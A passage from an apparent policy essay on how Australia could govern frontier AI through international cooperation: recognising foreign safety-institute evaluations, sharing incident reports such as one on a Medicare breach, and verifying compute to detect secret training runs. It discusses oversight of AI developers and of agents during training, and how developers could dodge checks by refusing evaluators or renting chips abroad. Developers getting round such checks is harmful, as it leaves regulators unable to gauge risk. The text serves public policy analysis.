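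The main weakness of this approach is that even the British institute, which is among the most experienced, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A House of Commons committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator with legal powers to require independent checks and pause high-risk training. Until Britain creates one, Australia would be relying on evaluations that developers could have refused or restricted.

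Australian law could make up for some of this by accepting a foreign evaluation only if the institute had seen the unreleased model, chosen its own tests and sent the full results to the Australian regulator. A developer could still turn the institute away in London, but it would then have no valid evaluation in Australia. The law should also specify how recent an evaluation must be and which risks it must cover, because a test of a finished model's hacking skills is weak evidence of how well the developer watches its agents during training.

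Governments may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. American and British government testers helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US Commerce Department's testing centre later judged both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong. The Commerce Department itself had ordered the suspension. Australia could accept another institute's measurements and still decide for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

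### Sharing incident reports

Agreements between governments to share incident reports would help in cases like the Medicare breach, where the developer and the victim are in different countries. Each government could promise to warn any other whose systems were affected, perhaps within 24 hours of receiving a report. Australia now depends on luck or goodwill for such a warning. The reports that Anthropic promised Lutnick in June go to the American government, which has no published duty to pass them on.

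Governments can only share reports they receive, and neither California's law nor the EU's clearly required a report on the Medicare breach. Sharing agreements could therefore add to an Australian reporting duty, by covering companies that do not operate in Australia, but could not replace it.

A report's confidentiality protections would have to apply in every country that received it. Suppose Australia promised not to use a company's report to penalise it, then sent a copy to a country that had made no such promise. That country could then fine the company for what it had admitted to Australia. The countries could agree to respect each other's limits on use, or first exchange only the technical details needed to protect other systems.

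### Checking computing power across borders

Mutual recognition works only for developers that agree to an evaluation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how secret training runs could be found with an international version of the scheme in which compute providers check that a developer has notified the authorities of a large run. The board considers this technically feasible and believes inspectors could now or soon verify the amount and location of compute.

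If a system covered only some countries, developers could avoid it by renting chips in a country that had not joined. Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. He thinks this is possible because only one to three companies worldwide carry out some steps in making the chips, compared with between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

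This would make chip supplies leverage over countries that neither host frontier companies nor care about selling to them. But the countries that design and make the chips would hold most of that leverage, and Australia could use it only with their cooperation. It would also do little about chips a country had already bought.

Rival governments would need stronger proof than a cloud company's records. Of the experts consulted by the UN board, the most optimistic thought hardware that could provide it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Another of the board's ideas is for rival countries to jointly build and guard neutral data centres, so that each could check sensitive work without handing over its secrets. Belfield expects institutions on this scale to take years or decades to build.
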